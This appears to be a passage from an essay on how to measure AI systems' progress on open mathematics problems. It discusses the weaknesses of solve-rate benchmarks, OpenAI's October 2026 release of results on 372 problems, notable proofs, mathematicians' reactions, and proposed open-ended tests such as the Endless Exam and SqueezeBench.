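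The fraction solved depends heavily on the list. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of the OEIS sample but none of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures, even though it had a larger budget for the conjectures.

The OpenProblemBench scores also depend on the judge. Astra's 14.0% is an average of four rates that range from 11.0% to 18.3%. The highest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Sol also rated its own answers higher than any other judge did, and every model from another company got its lowest score from Sol. Without a formal proof or a human referee, we can't tell whether Sol favours answers that resemble its own or is better at finding mistakes in the others.

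Unsound proofs are a reasonable worry. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined AlphaProof Nexus's best failed drafts, they often found that the system had moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma, which restated the problem in slightly different words. Other drafts relied on supposedly established theorems that don't exist. Lean rejects proofs with such gaps, however plausible they look.

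### One list, several unsolved fractions

Astra scored two on FrontierMath Erdős but came close to scoring three. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI's software charged it at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. This gave Astra a larger budget than intended, and it spent $405 disproving problem 1. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this solution because it cost more than $300.

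Problem 1 may be the oldest open Erdős problem. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". If we choose any of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 and add them up, every choice gives a different total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that with *n* such numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. People had found sets for which the fraction was about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as we like. Whether this counts in the benchmark depends on whether the limit is $300 or $500.

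In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra also proved problems 548 and 571, bringing its total to five. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Its 14 successful attempts were all on those five conjectures, including six out of six on problem 74 and four out of four on problem 126, while 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. Astra could solve two problems reliably, a few occasionally, and most not at all, so a 3% solve rate doesn't mean that it had a 3% chance on each problem.

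The official scores are also a weak basis for comparing models. If two equally good systems found two solutions between them, one of them would have found both about half the time. The results for individual problems are much stronger evidence of a real difference than the official scores of 3% and 0%, even though Astra's set-up varied a little between attempts. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts and never spent more than $271. The other four models made eight attempts at the same two problems, with $300 for each attempt, and failed every time.

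The online edition of Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark also tracks solutions by anybody, human or AI. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. That left 75% unsolved by anyone, compared with 97% unsolved by Astra in the official run and 93% unsolved by Astra across all attempts.

### How the fraction can mislead

Some test-makers, including Epoch AI with FrontierMath: Open Problems, remove problems once somebody has solved them. The remaining problems tend to be harder, so the solve rate can fall even as AI systems improve. Suppose a list has 40 easy problems, 15 medium ones and 45 hard ones. This year's best system solves only the easy ones and scores 40%, and the test-makers remove them. Next year's best system can solve the medium ones as well, so it would have scored 55% on the original list. But it can solve only 15 of the 60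 remaining problems, so it scores 25%.

Bloom hoped for something like this when he started his website. He expected modern techniques to clear up the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". That would be useful for mathematicians, but it would make the solve rate on the remaining problems a poor guide to progress.

Published solutions also pose a problem, because a model trained on them might remember the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore suggest comparing models only on the conjectures that were still open when the newest model's training ended. For a future model that had seen all 17 solutions, this would leave 51 conjectures. Astra would score zero on those, because the filter would remove every conjecture it solved. The filter allows a fair comparison between two new models, but it exaggerates the gap between a new model and an old one.

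Adding problems to a list can raise or lower the fraction that remains unsolved. If a list has 100 problems, 50 of them unsolved, adding 100 tedious calculations that nobody has bothered to do raises the unsolved fraction from 50% to 75%. If a computer then finishes those calculations overnight, the fraction falls to 25%, even though nobody has made any progress on the original problems.

Some problems may also have no attainable answer. A Lean benchmark that accepts both proofs and disproofs can handle false conjectures, but it gives no credit for a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. The lowest possible unsolved fraction may therefore be above zero, and nobody knows by how much. If four successive systems leave 50%, 35%, 31% and 30% of a list unsolved, AI progress may have stalled, or the remaining problems may be unsolvable.

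Giving every problem equal weight hides differences in importance. OpenProblemBench includes Goldbach's conjecture from 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, alongside a question from a paper first posted in 2025. Each is worth 1.2% of the score. FrontierMath Erdős includes the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A proof that it is 5 would also refute the other two, so a single theorem would be worth 4.4%, more than Astra's official score.

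Systems with very different abilities can also get the same percentage. On a list of 20 easy problems and 80 hard ones, one system might solve only the 20 easy problems, while another solves 4 easy problems and 16 hard ones. Both score 20%, but most mathematicians would be far more interested in the second.

### Why there is no fraction of all open problems

We can't avoid these choices by counting every open problem in mathematics. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, call open questions an "indefinitely extendable class". Mathematicians keep posing new ones, and mathematical language can express infinitely many statements, so there will always be infinitely many statements that nobody has proved or refuted.

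Dean and Naibo also argue that finding proofs will remain inherently difficult for computers, because no algorithm can settle every statement. Their evidence in 2024 was that AI's successes were forms of brute-force search and had settled only logically simple statements. AI has since proved general theorems, so that evidence is out of date. But the supply of open questions is endless whether or not Dean and Naibo are right about the difficulty.

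A finite catalogue doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody has to decide what goes into it. In November, Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set AI agents to work on open problems, listed 57,410 such problems. If AI solved all 652 problems that were open on Bloom's list in September, the unsolved fraction of this larger catalogue would fall by little more than one percentage point.

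To generalize beyond the problems we test, we need a sampling rule. Adamczewski, for example, drew 100 conjectures at random from 492 that Gemini had picked from a collection of 2,649 open OEIS conjectures. Fable's 44% on this sample is therefore a reasonable estimate for the 492, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. It is not an estimate for all 2,649, because Gemini picked the 492 deliberately, and it is even less informative about mathematics as a whole.

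A more ambitious rule might be to draw problems at random from all conjectures that appeared in certain journals between 2000 and 2020 and were discussed in several later papers. People would disagree about which journals to choose, but once they agreed on a rule, a statement such as "AI can solve 30% of these" would have a clear meaning.

### A better version of the measure

A better test would freeze the list before anyone ran a system on it. Solved problems would stay in the denominator, and new problems would go on a new list. This is hard because mathematicians keep working on the problems. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, assembled 29 open problems, but solutions to two of them appeared while the paper was in preparation.

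Every system would also need the same budget, tools and instructions. Instructions can matter a great deal. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it nobody knew the answer, so they learned to persuade it that the problem was easier than it was. Access to the literature has mattered less so far. An offline library of 476,000 papers didn't improve scores on the OEIS sample, and on OpenProblemBench, Qwen solved five problems whether or not it had web access.

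Before the test, specialists would rate each problem's difficulty, and the results would show a separate solve rate for each level. These rates would distinguish the two hypothetical systems that both scored 20%. Epoch AI's Open Problems already uses tiers to rate problems by significance. Erdős also rated problems in advance, by offering larger cash prizes for those he considered harder or more important.

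The test-makers would publish every failure and what it cost. Adamczewski reports that Opus spent an average of $10 on each OEIS conjecture it resolved, but that average leaves out the 345 it failed to resolve. If each of those used the full $50, the true cost was about $127 per solution. For FrontierMath Erdős, the equivalent figure is about $10,000, although the two successful attempts cost only $218 and $247. OpenAI's October release did include the total number of problems, reporting 372 solutions to about 4,000. Knowing the total lets us distinguish a superhuman system that solves 200 problems out of 1,000 from one that solves 5 through persistence.

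FrontierMath Erdős meets most of these conditions. It has a frozen list, a fixed budget and a record of failures, but Bloom chose the conjectures as a group and did not rate the difficulty of each one. The list is also small and covers only the areas that Erdős liked. Seven of its problems are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, so one new idea might solve several of them.

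### Would it stay unsaturated above the human level?

When Bloom chose the 68 conjectures, nobody had solved any of them, so the mathematical profession's score was zero. In one sense, a system that solves even one has exceeded the human level.

But the number of conjectures people had solved doesn't show how many they could solve. To estimate that, somebody would have to record how many conjectures mathematicians solved without AI over the same period, and pay some mathematicians to try. If specialists like Alon stop working on the problems, the human score will be low for reasons unrelated to ability.

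Any fixed list will also run out of unsolved problems. People and AI solved a quarter of FrontierMath Erdős in less than three months. At that rate, the remaining 51 conjectures would be solved in less than nine months, though they may well take longer, because they are probably harder and a single release accounted for many of the 17 solutions. Even so, a list that had room for improvement in September could be close to saturation within a year or two.

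New lists can restore room to measure improvement, provided that somebody also runs the old systems on them. Suppose that last year's best system solved 40% of the old list and this year's solves 30% of a new one. We can't judge progress from these figures alone. If last year's system solves only 5% of the new list, we know that the new problems are harder and the new system is better. Test-makers could link each list to the next in this way for as long as the old systems remain available.

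Fixed lists would also need enough good problems. Computers can help produce them. For example, a program called Graffiti posed a conjecture in 1996 that AlphaProof Nexus later proved. But the OEIS results suggest that hundreds of open conjectures are much easier to find than 68 that specialists care about. The scale could continue far above the human level, but its value would depend on whether people could still tell which of the harder problems were worth solving.

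## OpenAI's release of October 2026: 372 problems out of about 4,000

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI also disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Google DeepMind's run through Bloom's catalogue had covered 700.

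The attempts were fairly cheap. OpenAI said the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the top tier of its chatbot. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt. By comparison, about 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes a month earlier.

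Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how it chose the problems. Henry Wilton, a group theorist who cares about more than a dozen of them, complained about this in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

### How much of it is right?

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the underlying count, 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts. (The three missing manuscripts are probably the ones OpenAI had withdrawn by then.) The 42% is therefore a share of manuscripts, and because many problems have more than one manuscript, the share of the 372 problems with a Lean proof could be quite different.

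By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the 722 manuscripts, but people had only four days to find mistakes, and hardly anyone had read the papers. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Leech and colleagues add that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the original problems. They also note that repairs are normal in research at this level.

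The papers were hard to read. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems. The colleague found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

### 9.3%, 5.9% and 45%

OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9.3%, but some of those results are partial. According to the company, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Settling a special case might mean proving a statement only in three dimensions when the question was about every dimension.

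| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | About 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |

The 5.9% figure is fairer to compare with tests such as FrontierMath Erdős, which give no credit for special cases. It would fall if more proofs turned out to be wrong.

Including the failures also raises the cost per solution. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. But OpenAI's average covers only the results, and the failed attempts may have cost more or less.

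Leech and colleagues call the October result of 372 in 4,000 research problems (9.3%) "insanely impressive", but they note that this rate is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. In making this comparison, they don't identify the problems behind the 45%, so we can't tell from the drop whether the model got better or worse.

One model could produce both figures. Suppose that 600 of the 4,000 problems were about as hard as the earlier ones, and that the model got results on 45% of these, or 270. If it also got results on 3% of the other 3,400, or 102, the total would be 372.

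A third rate, about 2%, had circulated in August. On his blog, the number theorist Frank Calegari repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get that month's ten results (*OpenAI, updated*, Persiflage, 2026). He didn't know how reliable the source was, and a reader replied that OpenAI was also said to have plenty of unreleased results. So it would be wrong to read 2% in August and 9.3% in October as a fivefold improvement in two months.

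### The other 3,600 problems

The model had no reported result on about 90% of the problems, which is decent evidence against the strongest claims about it. A "vastly superhuman" AI in Jacob Hilton's sense would settle within hours anything a mathematician could settle in ten years. A good mathematician could very probably solve some of the remaining 3,600 or so problems in ten years, and the model failed on all of them, apparently with a few hours to work on each.

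The failures don't show that the problems are beyond the model. It might solve many of them with ten times the computing power or a second prompt. Others may have no attainable answer.

They also don't show that people are better. The problems were open, so nobody had solved any of the 4,000, including the 234 that the model then solved. We would like to know how fast people would have solved them. If mathematicians normally solved 1% of such a list each year, 234 solutions would be nearly six years of the profession's work, and at 0.1% a year, almost sixty. Nobody has measured the rate for this list, and measuring it would require knowing which problems were on it.

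A list of the roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve would be more useful than the number alone. Other companies could test their own models on the same problems, and specialists could say which ones they had expected the model to solve.

The model seems to have done better on famous problems than on the rest. Leech and colleagues report that the results cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, on a ranking compiled by AI. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model made progress on 18% of them, and if it tried fewer, the rate was higher. In either case, the rate on the remaining problems was at most about 8%. This is evidence against a less flattering explanation of the successes, that perhaps a tenth of all open problems are much easier than people think and the model found those. That would explain the overall success rate of 8% or 9%, but a model that was only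 solving neglected problems should have done worse on the famous ones.

This argument has weaknesses. AI systems might give high rankings to the kinds of problems they are good at, and OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems, as it did in at least one case.

### A strip with no zeros

That case was the result people talked about most, and it concerned the zeta function. Mathematicians have known since the 1890s that the function's infinitely many non-trivial zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker result in 199 pages, that none of them has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out a quarter of the strip in total.

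A zero with real part *s* makes the number of primes up to *x* oscillate around its predicted value by roughly *x*^*s*, so zeros further to the right cause larger errors. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrow region at the edge of the strip, and that region gets ever thinner further up. The real parts of zeros could therefore have come arbitrarily close to 1, and nobody could rule out errors of about *x*^0.999.

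The new theorem limits the error to about *x*^(7/8). For example, we expect around 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes up to 10⁸⁰, and the theorem limits the error to only about 10⁷⁰. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to about 10⁴⁰. The theorem also applies to the functions in the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians call this the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and had not expected to see it proved. Tim Santens writes in Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of it as "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote Calegari, who described it as an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for one of the release's proofs.

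It is a good test of the hindsight argument because the ratings made beforehand were so high. A lower rating followed almost at once. Under the heading of originality, Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" from a post on X and add a question mark. The manuscript contains a new sieve (a way of counting primes by crossing out multiples), but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

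Leech and colleagues published on 10 October, when almost nobody had digested the proof. That was too early for this to be the familiar pattern of amazement followed by recognition. Any judgment of the proof's originality at that point was mostly a judgment of the methods it used. "Combine two known methods" is a short hint, but it would have helped an expert only if it had included the names of the methods, and the number theorists who knew both had not combined them.

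The people who did study the proof sounded no less impressed. On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering". However, a theorem with enormous consequences can have an easy proof, so the implications don't show how difficult the result was to prove.

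OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. The result would not count on a strict test with a fixed budget, just as GPT-6 Astra's $405 disproof did not count in FrontierMath Erdős. Excluding it barely changes the 9.3% but removes the example that best supports the claim of exceptional ability at low cost.

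The full Riemann hypothesis fell six weeks later, so the strip is now mainly of interest as a step on the way.

### Equations that no algorithm can sort

The second result is about equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Its only whole-number solutions are *x* = 3 with *y* = 5 or −5. It has infinitely many more solutions in fractions, including *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000. Other equations have fractional solutions and no whole ones, and many have neither.

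In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to determine, for any equation of this kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A search will eventually find a solution if there is one, but it will never end if there is none. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure works for every equation. For any computer program, we can write down an equation that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops, so a procedure that worked for every equation could also determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing had shown no algorithm can do.

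The same question remained open for fractions, where it is known as Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers. The obvious plan was to reuse the 1970 theorem. Mathematicians would start with an equation about whole numbers and add equations that have a solution in fractions only when the original unknowns are whole. A procedure for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which the theorem rules out. But nobody could find the extra equations, and a conjecture by Barry Mazur implies that there aren't any.

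The model's 62-page proof reaches the same negative answer for fractions without singling out the whole numbers in this way. It relies on two other new theorems from the same release, one about elliptic curves, the family that includes *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Leech and colleagues describe both theorems as unconfirmed. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%.

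It is too early to say whether this solution will look easy. One hint would be to stop trying to define the whole numbers, but an expert might have found that only mildly useful because it rules out just one approach. The remaining hints would have to lead the expert to two theorems that nobody had proved. That sequence of hints looks long by Gowers's measure, unless number theorists find a shortcut, as mathematicians did within weeks for the unit distance problem.

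Neither of these two results is a counterexample, and only 78 of the 372 (21%) are. In August, Gowers observed that most of AI's famous successes were counterexamples, but the October results show that AI can do more than find them.

### What the specialists made of it

Roman Sauer was surprised to find his favourite trick in the model's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he says "could not be farther apart". The trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. Both papers also appear in the solutions.

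Sauer called these solutions "deeply creative" and wrote that he was stunned, even though he already knew their main ingredient. The hindsight argument suggests that this knowledge should have made them seem ordinary to him. Knowing the trick well may instead have made him more aware of how unlikely it was to work there. His reaction also fits Bloom's picture of AI filling gaps between ideas that people already had. A proof can use only old methods and still be one that an expert would never have found, because it can be hard to think of applying a known method to a particular problem.

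The editors of Proofs and Prompts had asked for gut reactions, and some of these reactions may not last. Xiaolei Wu found that the list included almost all the major open problems in group theory. Wu had tried one of them, on a group called Thompson's group F, many times with ChatGPT, and had expected a day like this to come about a year later than it did. Some people on social media were still claiming that the problems solved in their own fields weren't so important, but Wu wrote, "I guess I had already passed that stage."

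Those people changed their opinion of the problems as soon as they heard that AI had solved them. They had hardly had time to read any proofs, so they can't have been misled by how easy the proofs looked. Their reaction is closer to the AI effect than to hindsight bias, and it would be just as likely if nobody understood the proof.

The model also settled RL versus L by proving that random choices don't allow a program with very little memory to solve more problems. The computer scientist Omer Reingold, who works in this area, joked that he had kept quiet about Navier–Stokes and only saw how serious things were when AI reached RL versus L.

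Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its procedure and training for us to tell how general the system is. It might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that works only where a computer can check the answer. This is a fair point about abilities outside mathematics. Marcus's claim that we know nothing about the failure rate was too strong, because OpenAI had published the total number of attempts.

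### The Unique Games Conjecture and Gowers's bet

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, looks the least ordinary so far. The conjecture concerns problems where the best answer is too hard to find, so we settle for a good one. Suppose we want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more (assuming P ≠ NP), and that the same general technique is the best possible for a range of similar problems.

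Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She thought the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", cited earlier results without explaining why they applied, and was impossible to read without an AI's help. Instead of either of the two codes that researchers in the area normally use, the paper centred on "a completely new bizarre code" (a way of storing information with a great deal of redundancy), built by "some crazy recursive construction".

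She also suspected there might be a more natural proof, based on a code people already find natural. If someone finds one, the problem may look easier. But the model's own proof, which has a Lean certificate, seemed alien to this expert rather than like something she should have thought of.

Gowers clearly won the first part of his May bet, that progress would not plateau soon. The second part, that there would be many solutions that were hard to explain away in hindsight, looks right as well, although 372 is a misleading measure of how right. The problem about the zeta function was not open because people had neglected it, and neither was a conjecture on which people like Moshkovitz had spent much of their careers. But Gowers said "many", and we can't tell whether a proof looks easy in hindsight until people have understood it. On 7 October Aaronson thought that humans had understood almost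 none of the proofs. By the 19th, experts had worked through the one on the zeta function, and it had held up. That is a good start, but people still have several hundred proofs to work through.

Gowers later set a stricter test, which required a proof like the cap-set one. The Unique Games method may well be new and hard to find by accident, but it didn't seem natural to Moshkovitz on first reading.

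### "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done"

That sentence comes from a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics condemning the release. Many people mocked it on social media, and Aaronson imagined G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all those strange identities.

In his serious reply, Aaronson made three objections to the demand that nobody use AI to solve mathematicians' open problems. It comes with no argument that it would benefit the public, as opposed to mathematicians' careers. It violates the principle that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, "even a hated corporation". And nobody could enforce it once anyone with a subscription has a model this capable. He did want mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, both towards mathematics and in how fast they develop AI.

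He was right about permission, but Wilton had made a better complaint. Wilton sees open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, useful partly for measuring progress. A release of this size uses up a large part of that resource in a day. If the company also keeps its selection of problems to itself, the profession loses the problems without getting a proper measurement.

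Aaronson doubted that any of the results would have direct practical uses. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform. The best method since the 1960s had taken about *n* log *n* steps, and the new one replaces log *n* with log *n* to the power of about 0.9999999999999, an improvement too small to notice in practice. He expected practical value to come later, if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 results and used them for other things.

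Calegari also puts understanding first. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), written after the full Riemann hypothesis was resolved, he began with "Amazing!" and then repeated what he tells his students, that mathematics is not a race to be the first to prove something "by button pressing". He thinks this is a bad time to seek personal glory from proving theorems, but that people who want to understand mathematics have a lot to look forward to.

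## Two tests designed to have no ceiling: the Endless Exam and AI's First Exam

Any fixed list of problems eventually runs out, so *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes designing tests that don't saturate at the human level and need little human input as a big open research challenge. Two proposals from 2026 address this challenge. In the Endless Exam, AI systems build mathematical objects, and a better object always gets a higher score. In AI's First Exam, the AI writes the questions and people try to answer them.

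### Scoring an object against the record

*The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) collects 14 families of problems about finding the largest or smallest object that obeys certain rules. One family is about finding large cap sets, and others involve graphs, codes and arrangements of points. Every family has parameters, such as the number of features on each card in the cap-set problem, and changing a parameter produces a new problem under the same rules. The first release contains 69 problems, and as far as Zhang knows, nobody has found the best possible answer to any of them.

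A program checks that a submitted object obeys the rules and measures its size, *a*. It then compares *a* with a reference size, *h*, to get the object's relative quality:

- *a*/*h* if larger objects are better
- *h*/*a* if smaller objects are better
- 0 if the answer is invalid or missing

For 30 of the problems, *h* is the best published result. For the other 39, it is a baseline that Zhang generated with standard constructions and short computer searches. The overall score is the average relative quality multiplied by 100, so a system that matched every reference would score 100.

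One problem amounts to designing an airline network that serves as many airports as possible. Each airport can have direct routes to at most four others, and passengers must be able to get from any airport to any other in at most five flights. The record is 364 airports. GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, produced a valid network of 203, which has a relative quality of 203/364, or about 0.558. If systems were graded only on whether they beat the record, networks of 203 and 363 airports would both count as failures.

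The ratio is also useful beyond the record, as the history of Schur colourings illustrates. The task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to *N* so that two numbers of the same colour never add up to a third number of that colour. (Adding a number to itself counts too.) With two colours we can reach 4 by making 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. The number 5 then can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

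With eight colours, an older method reached 5,041. Mathematicians later reached 5,286 and then 5,362. Divided by the old record, these results score 1.049 and 1.064, so the scores show how far each result beat the record. The exam now uses 5,362 as its reference, so 5,286 would score only 0.986. Scores are therefore comparable only within one release of the exam.

This kind of scoring avoids the problem of hindsight. A network of 400 airports would score 1.099 even if every expert who saw it thought the design was obvious.

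### What the models scored

Zhang tested nine models without tools, giving them one response per problem and a limit of 128,000 tokens. Zhang also tested three of the models with code execution, web access and up to two hours per problem. The table shows some of the results, all at high reasoning effort.

| System | Overall score | Average on 30 published records | Average on 39 baselines | Gap closed |
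|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.6 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.9 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with tools | 119.4 | 0.96 | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra with tools | 143.2 | 0.998 | 1.76 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with tools | 180.1 | 0.985 | 2.43 | 7.5% |

No system beat any of the 30 published records. With tools, Astra matched 29 of them, and Luna and Opus matched 23 each. But the models could search the web for published constructions and copy them, so these matches are weak evidence of mathematical ability. The results without tools are better evidence, and they separate the models clearly even though none broke a record.

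Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.9 at medium effort but only 43.7 at high effort, because at high effort it reached the 128,000-token limit on 32 of the 69 problems.

"Gap closed" measures how far a system has moved from the reference towards a limit, *b*, that mathematicians have proved nobody can pass. When larger objects are better, the formula is

ln(*a*/*h*) / ln(*b*/*h*),

and any result that doesn't improve on the reference counts as zero. In the airline problem, no network can have more than 485 airports. A network of 400 would close ln(400/364)/ln(485/364), or about 33% of the gap. The averages in the table cover the 64 problems with a proven limit. All the progress was on problems with Zhang's baselines, since nobody beat a published record. The low percentages don't necessarily mean that much better objects exist, because the best possible object may fall well short of the proven limit.

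### Can a system finish the Endless Exam?

The formula has no maximum, but most of the problems do. A network of 485 airports would score 1.33, the highest possible score on that problem. Another problem is to put 24 people into groups of six so that any three people are together in at least one group, using as few groups as possible. The record is 116 groups, and mathematicians have proved that at least 112 are necessary, so no score can exceed 116/112, or about 1.036. Other problems leave much more room, such as Schur colourings with seven colours, where the proven limit is 8.1 times the record.

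The format of the answers can set a lower maximum. One problem asks for as many strings of 64 digits as possible, using only 0, 1 and 2, such that any three strings have a position where all three digits differ. Zhang's baseline has 19,683 strings. With tools, Opus found 531,441, which is 27 times as many. The accepted formats can't describe a larger set, so Opus reached the ceiling on this problem.

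That answer contributed 39 of Opus's 180 points. Astra's score of 9 on the same problem was worth 13 points, so this problem accounts for 26 points of Opus's 37-point lead. The rest of the lead came from ten problems about placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Astra was slightly ahead on the other 58 problems.

Because the exam averages uncapped ratios, a very large gain on one problem can raise the overall score more than small improvements on every published record. A system that beat all 30 records by 5% each would amaze mathematicians, but it would score only about 2 points higher than one that matched them. Opus gained nearly 38 points by going from the baseline to 27 times the baseline on a single problem.

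Many of the baselines are also weak. On six of the triangle problems, Zhang let the baseline search run for ten minutes instead of ten seconds, and the baselines roughly doubled. With tools, the three models averaged between 2.1 and 2.9 on the triangle problems, so ten-minute searches might have halved those scores. In a problem about codes, Astra and Opus scored 1.009 because the baseline used a component with 107 code words, when somebody had already published one with 108. The average on the 30 published records is therefore a much better guide than the overall score to how close AI is to the best human results.

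When a problem is finished, Zhang proposes changing its parameters. With six features per card, the cap-set problem is finished because the record of 112 cards equals the proven limit. With twelve features, the record is 12,928, well below the limit of 50,571.

But larger problems aren't always harder. Astra produced a twelve-feature cap set of 12,544 cards by joining every card in a six-feature set of 112 to every card in the same set (112 × 112 = 12,544). That scored 0.97 but required little beyond the six-feature solution and a standard trick. Networks are a better example of rising difficulty. When each airport had at most three routes, Astra averaged 0.95 with a limit of six flights, 0.66 with eight and 0.30 with ten.

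Individual problems can saturate, but the supply of new ones is endless. The examiners would still need good baselines for the larger problems, which few mathematicians may have worked on. A score of 1.2 would be a major result against a record that people had tried to beat for decades, but it might not be worth publishing against a baseline set last week.

### Better objects and better theorems

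A system could also get very good at building objects without getting better at explaining them. Epoch AI's Open Problems benchmark also needs a program to check the answers, and Epoch AI similarly acknowledges that such problems tend to be concrete and may not require "theory building".

Gowers chose the 2016 cap-set proof as his example of the kind of mathematics that would convince him. The proof shows that very large cap sets can't exist. If a system discovered it during the Endless Exam, the discovery would lower the limit in the formula for the gap, but the system would get no credit, because the cap-set problems reward only finding larger sets.

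*SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) counts both kinds of progress. It has ten problems, each about a quantity that depends on a whole number *n* and has no known formula. For each problem, it records the best proven lower and upper bounds. A new entry must give a bound for every *n* and include a Lean proof that the bound is correct, never worse than the current record, and better for at least one *n*. The entry then becomes the new record.

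One of the problems is to find the shortest ruler with *n* marks that never measures the same distance twice. For example, a ruler with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 measures every distance from 1 to 6 in exactly one way. A system can lower the upper bound on the shortest length by finding a shorter ruler, but to raise the lower bound it has to prove that no ruler below a certain length works. For 28 marks, the upper bound is now 585 and the lower bound is 536.

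Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had 82 entries accepted and improved all 20 records. Agents based on newer models then had another 60 entries accepted and improved 19 of the records again. Nearly all of this progress was catching up with published mathematics. One agent, for example, wrote the 2016 cap-set bound in Lean. The possible exception is a problem about triangles in networks, where an agent proved an upper bound of 140 for networks of 50 points. The best bound that Manrique and colleagues could derive from published work was 144.

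This benchmark can also stagnate, as Manrique and colleagues acknowledge. If no system can improve any record, all systems look equally able. Some progress would also take too much computation for the benchmark to check. For example, people know that the shortest ruler with 28 marks has length 585 only from an enormous computer search, which is too long to submit as a proof.

### When the AI sets the exam

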